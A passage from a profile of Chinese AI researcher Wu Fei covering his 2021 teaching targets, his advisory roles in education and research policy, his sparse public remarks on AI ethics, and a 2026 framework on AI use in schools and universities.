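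### The targets of 2021

In his 2021 teaching plan, Wu aimed to reach 800 universities in central and western China, 5,000 teachers and more than a million students over the next three years. He also planned about 20 textbooks. Zhejiang University doesn't appear to have published results for these targets, so the table gives the closest later figures.

| Target | Nearest later figure | Problem with the comparison |
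|---|---|---|
| 800 universities | None; AI+X was still expanding into these regions in March 2025 | No number of universities |
| 5,000 teachers | Teachers from 28 departments trained by October 2026 | Covers one university and counts departments |
| 1 million students | 143,674 online enrolments by January 2023 | Includes earlier years and possible repeat enrolments |
| About 20 textbooks | 36 titles in Pan's series | May include unpublished books |

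The textbook target is the most likely to have been met. The online course alone could hardly have reached a million students. Its last two full runs had about 9,000 enrolments each, and at that rate six runs over three years would add only about 53,000. Textbooks and Zhihai could have reached far more people, but the plan doesn't define what counts as reaching a student. Counting everyone who owned one of the books would give a very different total from counting only those who finished a course. Zhejiang University's *Top 5 universities in East China unite to launch revolutionary “AI+X” micro-major* (2025) describes the expansion into central and western China but gives no student numbers.

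## What are his advisory roles and his public views on AI ethics and governance?

Wu has advised the Chinese government on AI in universities, research funding and graduate degrees, but others made the final decisions. His own public remarks on AI ethics are short and general. The most detailed guidance he has helped write is a 2026 framework on AI in education, which he co-wrote with 19 others.

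### Advising the Ministry of Education

Wu headed the working group of the Ministry of Education's AI expert group from August 2018 to December 2020, its whole first term. The ministry set up the expert group in July 2018 to help carry out its *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*. The plan, issued that April, set goals up to 2030 for training AI specialists and improving university courses.

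The working group was the junior half of the expert group. According to China's Ministry of Education's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Education Regarding the Establishment* (2018), the senior half was an advisory group under Pan Yunhe, who had helped to train Wu's research team. The advisory group, whose members included several university presidents and Baidu's chief technology officer, advised universities on teaching AI, doing research and working with companies. Wu's group of university researchers did the advisory group's routine work, plus any special studies and tasks the ministry assigned. His deputies were Huang Tiejun of Peking University and Li Bo of Beihang University.

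The notice gave neither group the power to approve a degree programme, spend public money or make rules for universities. Wu may still have had a fair amount of influence, since the people who prepare papers for a committee of busy presidents often shape what it recommends. He also had close ties to some members of the committee, which included Pan and Wu Zhaohui, Zhejiang University's president at the time.

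It is much less clear what the working group produced. Wu's CVs list the post and its dates but no reports or recommendations. There is also no evidence of what the group advised on China's first undergraduate AI majors, which date from his term. Universities apply to the ministry for new majors, so the timing alone doesn't show that the group had a part in creating them.

### Research money and graduate degrees

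Wu's second role was in research funding. In December 2015 the Chinese Academy of Engineering approved a study of "AI 2.0", led by Pan. Beijing Normal University (2019) lists cross-media reasoning, which is close to Wu's field, among the study's six topics. Pan's group sent the central government a proposal in May 2016, and the government published a national AI plan in July 2017. That November the science ministry launched a large "New Generation AI" research programme.

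By late 2021 Wu was an expert on the programme's guidelines, according to Zhejiang University's teaching award nomination form. Such guidelines list the topics researchers can apply for money to study, so the people who help write them can affect a field before anyone applies. Other reviewers normally choose which applications succeed, and the ministry controls the money. The form gives only Wu's title, so it's unclear which guidelines he worked on or whether any of them concerned ethics or safety.

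The third role is in graduate education. The 2026 profile of Wu's team lists him as a member of the State Council Academic Degrees Committee's review group for intelligent science and technology. The committee oversees China's degree system. Each discipline has a review group of academics, which generally assesses universities' applications to offer graduate degrees and advises on standards, while the committee makes the final decisions.

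This is probably the most influential of his three advisory roles, because a university can't ignore the panel that assesses its plan for a new doctoral programme as easily as it can ignore general advice about AI teaching. But Wu is one of several members, and his part in any particular case isn't public.

### The 2020 article on China's AI plan

In June 2020 *Nature Machine Intelligence* published "Towards a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China", with Wu as first-named author. The article is about the national plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued on 20 July 2017 (in English, DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). An association of young AI scientists organised the writing and gathered views from universities and companies. The University of Science and Technology of China's *A Panorama of AI in China* names Zhu Mingjie, a former student of the university, as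 a co-first author.

The article mainly surveys policy and industry. According to Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI* (2020), it describes the plan's aim of turning large amounts of data into structured knowledge that helps people make decisions. By then, the science ministry had set up 15 national "open innovation platforms" and planned about 20 experimental zones by 2023. Wu and his co-authors listed face recognition, speech recognition and a market of about 840 million internet users among China's strengths.

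They named ethics as one of three challenges, along with a shortage of skilled people and an immature AI industry. Synced mentions ethics only briefly and doesn't connect it to any particular use of AI, even face recognition, where the ethical questions are fairly obvious.

The article is weak evidence of Wu's own views on governance. It had authors from 12 institutions, many of whom had worked on the plan it describes, so they were unlikely to criticize it harshly. It does show that in 2020, before chatbots drew wide attention to AI ethics, Wu was willing to put his name to an article that treated ethics as an unsolved problem.

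### What he has said himself

Wu usually talks to reporters about teaching. His clearest public remark on ethics is in Wu Yuexi's article of 27 October 2026. He told her, "Without AI, we will struggle to move forward" (没有人工智能，我们将举步维艰). Later, discussing embodied AI (AI that acts in the world through robots and other machines), he urged young people to "hold to the bottom line of civilisation and cultivate a humanistic spirit" (a rough translation of 坚守文明底线、涵养人文精神).

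"Bottom line" (底线) is a common Chinese expression for a limit that nobody should cross. Wu doesn't specify the limit here. He could have meant cheating, privacy, dangerous robots or all three. The article doesn't give the occasion for his remark. Together, the two remarks suggest that he sees ethics more as part of using AI well than as a reason to use it less.

In the article, people at the university compare AI literacy to water in a farming society and electricity in an industrial one, but Wu is not named as one of them. The article's argument that AI systems need human reasoning and experience built into them comes from Jiao Licheng, another researcher, not Wu.

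Two older documents are loosely related to AI ethics and governance. In his 2021 teaching plan, Wu briefly addressed industrial policy, saying he wanted to work with companies on training students and to help build a Chinese supply chain for AI technology. In the abstract of his 2019 talk on causal reasoning, he presented better explanations of causes as a way to advance AI. Such explanations could also help people check an AI system's decisions, but Wu didn't mention oversight.

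### Ethics in his books and the AI literacy report

The 20 or so textbooks that Wu planned in 2021 were to cover theory, algorithms, systems, chips, "ethics and safety" (伦理安全) and links with other subjects. It's unclear how much space ethics and safety would have had, but it might have been a whole book or a few chapters.

According to the blurb that Ji's newspaper printed, the motto of his popular book *走进人工智能* ("Stepping into Artificial Intelligence") is 知其意，悟其理，守其则，践其行, or roughly "know what it means, grasp how it works, keep its rules, put it into practice". The rules very likely include ethical ones, since the blurb also describes the book as giving equal weight to the scientific and the humanistic spirit. But ethics isn't one of the four main themes that the blurb lists, so it's probably a secondary theme throughout the book.

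In 2024 Zhejiang University published *大学生人工智能素养红皮书* (roughly, "Red Book on University Students' AI Literacy"). Ji describes the university as the first in China to publish such a report and names no author. Wu may well have contributed, because he was running the university's research centre for AI teaching by October 2024, but that doesn't establish that he wrote or led the report, or that the centre produced it. The report's views on ethics are best treated as the university's.

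The same caution applies to "governing AI well" (善治AI), the last of AI STEP's four aims. Wu Yuexi lists this aim, which sounds like training for future regulators, without describing any task or test for it. When Ji summarised the plan in June 2025, she mentioned courses, AI literacy, practical skills and AI models for particular subjects, but no separate aim for governance. She may have left it out for space or counted it as part of literacy.

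### The 2026 framework for schools and universities

The World Digital Education Alliance's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2026) gives a fuller account of responsible use, with guidelines for teachers, students and institutions. Scholars from Zhejiang University, Beijing Normal University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote it. Wu Fei is listed first among the 12 from Zhejiang.

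He is almost certainly the computer scientist. Five of the other 11, including Kuang Kun and Chen Jingyuan, belong to his research team, and three more shared his 2025 provincial teaching prize. His place in the list suggests that he led Zhejiang's part of the work, but it could simply reflect his rank. The acknowledgements don't record who wrote which part, so no clause can safely be read as his personal opinion.

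The framework's main device is to sort uses of AI into three groups. The table gives its examples for universities.

| Group | Uses of AI | What people must do themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Writing the core original chapters of a thesis; replacing a student's judgement in tasks such as clinical diagnosis or legal analysis | Complete the work independently |
| Limited | Organising literature; checking code | Form hypotheses, analyse critically and improve core algorithms |
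| Encouraged | Cleaning large sets of data; finding links between fields; helping to design complex systems | Concentrate on new theory |

Students should read the textbook and work out its main logic before they turn to AI. In research, they have to choose the topic, build the argument and reach the conclusions themselves, then disclose where AI helped. They should also protect research data and watch for biased output. If AI STEP means something similar, "governing AI well" mostly means governing one's own use of it.

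The line between the groups can be hard to draw because the framework gives students no clear test for when organising the literature turns into thinking about it. A student who asks a chatbot to sort 200 papers for a thesis is making limited use of it, which is fine if the student checks the sources and discloses the help. But if the chatbot also picks the ten most important papers, it has already shaped the argument.

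Enforcement is harder still. Under the framework, a university can't find a student guilty of misconduct on the result of an AI detector alone. It must also look at other evidence, have a person review the case and let the student respond. This is a good rule because detectors make mistakes and a false accusation can seriously harm a student, but it may also let a careful cheat go unpunished. The framework partly addresses this by having teachers look at work in progress and question students in person, which takes a lot of time in a large class.

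Similar rules apply to staff. Universities must not let an AI system make the final decision on admissions, prizes, promotions or punishments. A teacher who accepts a faulty AI assessment without checking it shares the blame for the result, and the supplier is responsible for defects in the product. The World Digital Education Alliance's framework gives everyone some responsibility, in proportion to their role, for harms that build up across the whole system, such as a wider gap between rich and poor regions or a general decline in critical thinking.

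None of this is binding. It's a reference for institutions writing their own rules, and it wouldn't oblige a supplier to compensate anyone. Its effect will depend on whether universities adopt it, and Wu is much better placed to bring that about at Zhejiang as dean than he was as a ministry adviser.

Under the framework, education authorities should also review the categories every year or two with technical experts, teachers, students and members of the public. A banned use can become limited only after a successful trial, and a limited use can become encouraged only if there is a plan for teaching people the skills to handle it.

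A major technical breakthrough, such as progress in artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human-level abilities), would trigger an emergency review. The clause is about keeping rules for education up to date and doesn't cover how to control AGI or whether anyone should build it. Another clause uses 对齐, the usual Chinese term for AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), to mean setting standards for how schools and universities use AI.

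Wu's remarks to Ji and Wu Yuexi, the abstract of his 2019 talk and Zhejiang University's 2022 profile of him contain nothing on alignment, loss of human control, catastrophic risk or how governments should regulate AI companies. These sources are mostly about teaching and research, so the omission doesn't show what he thinks about those questions.
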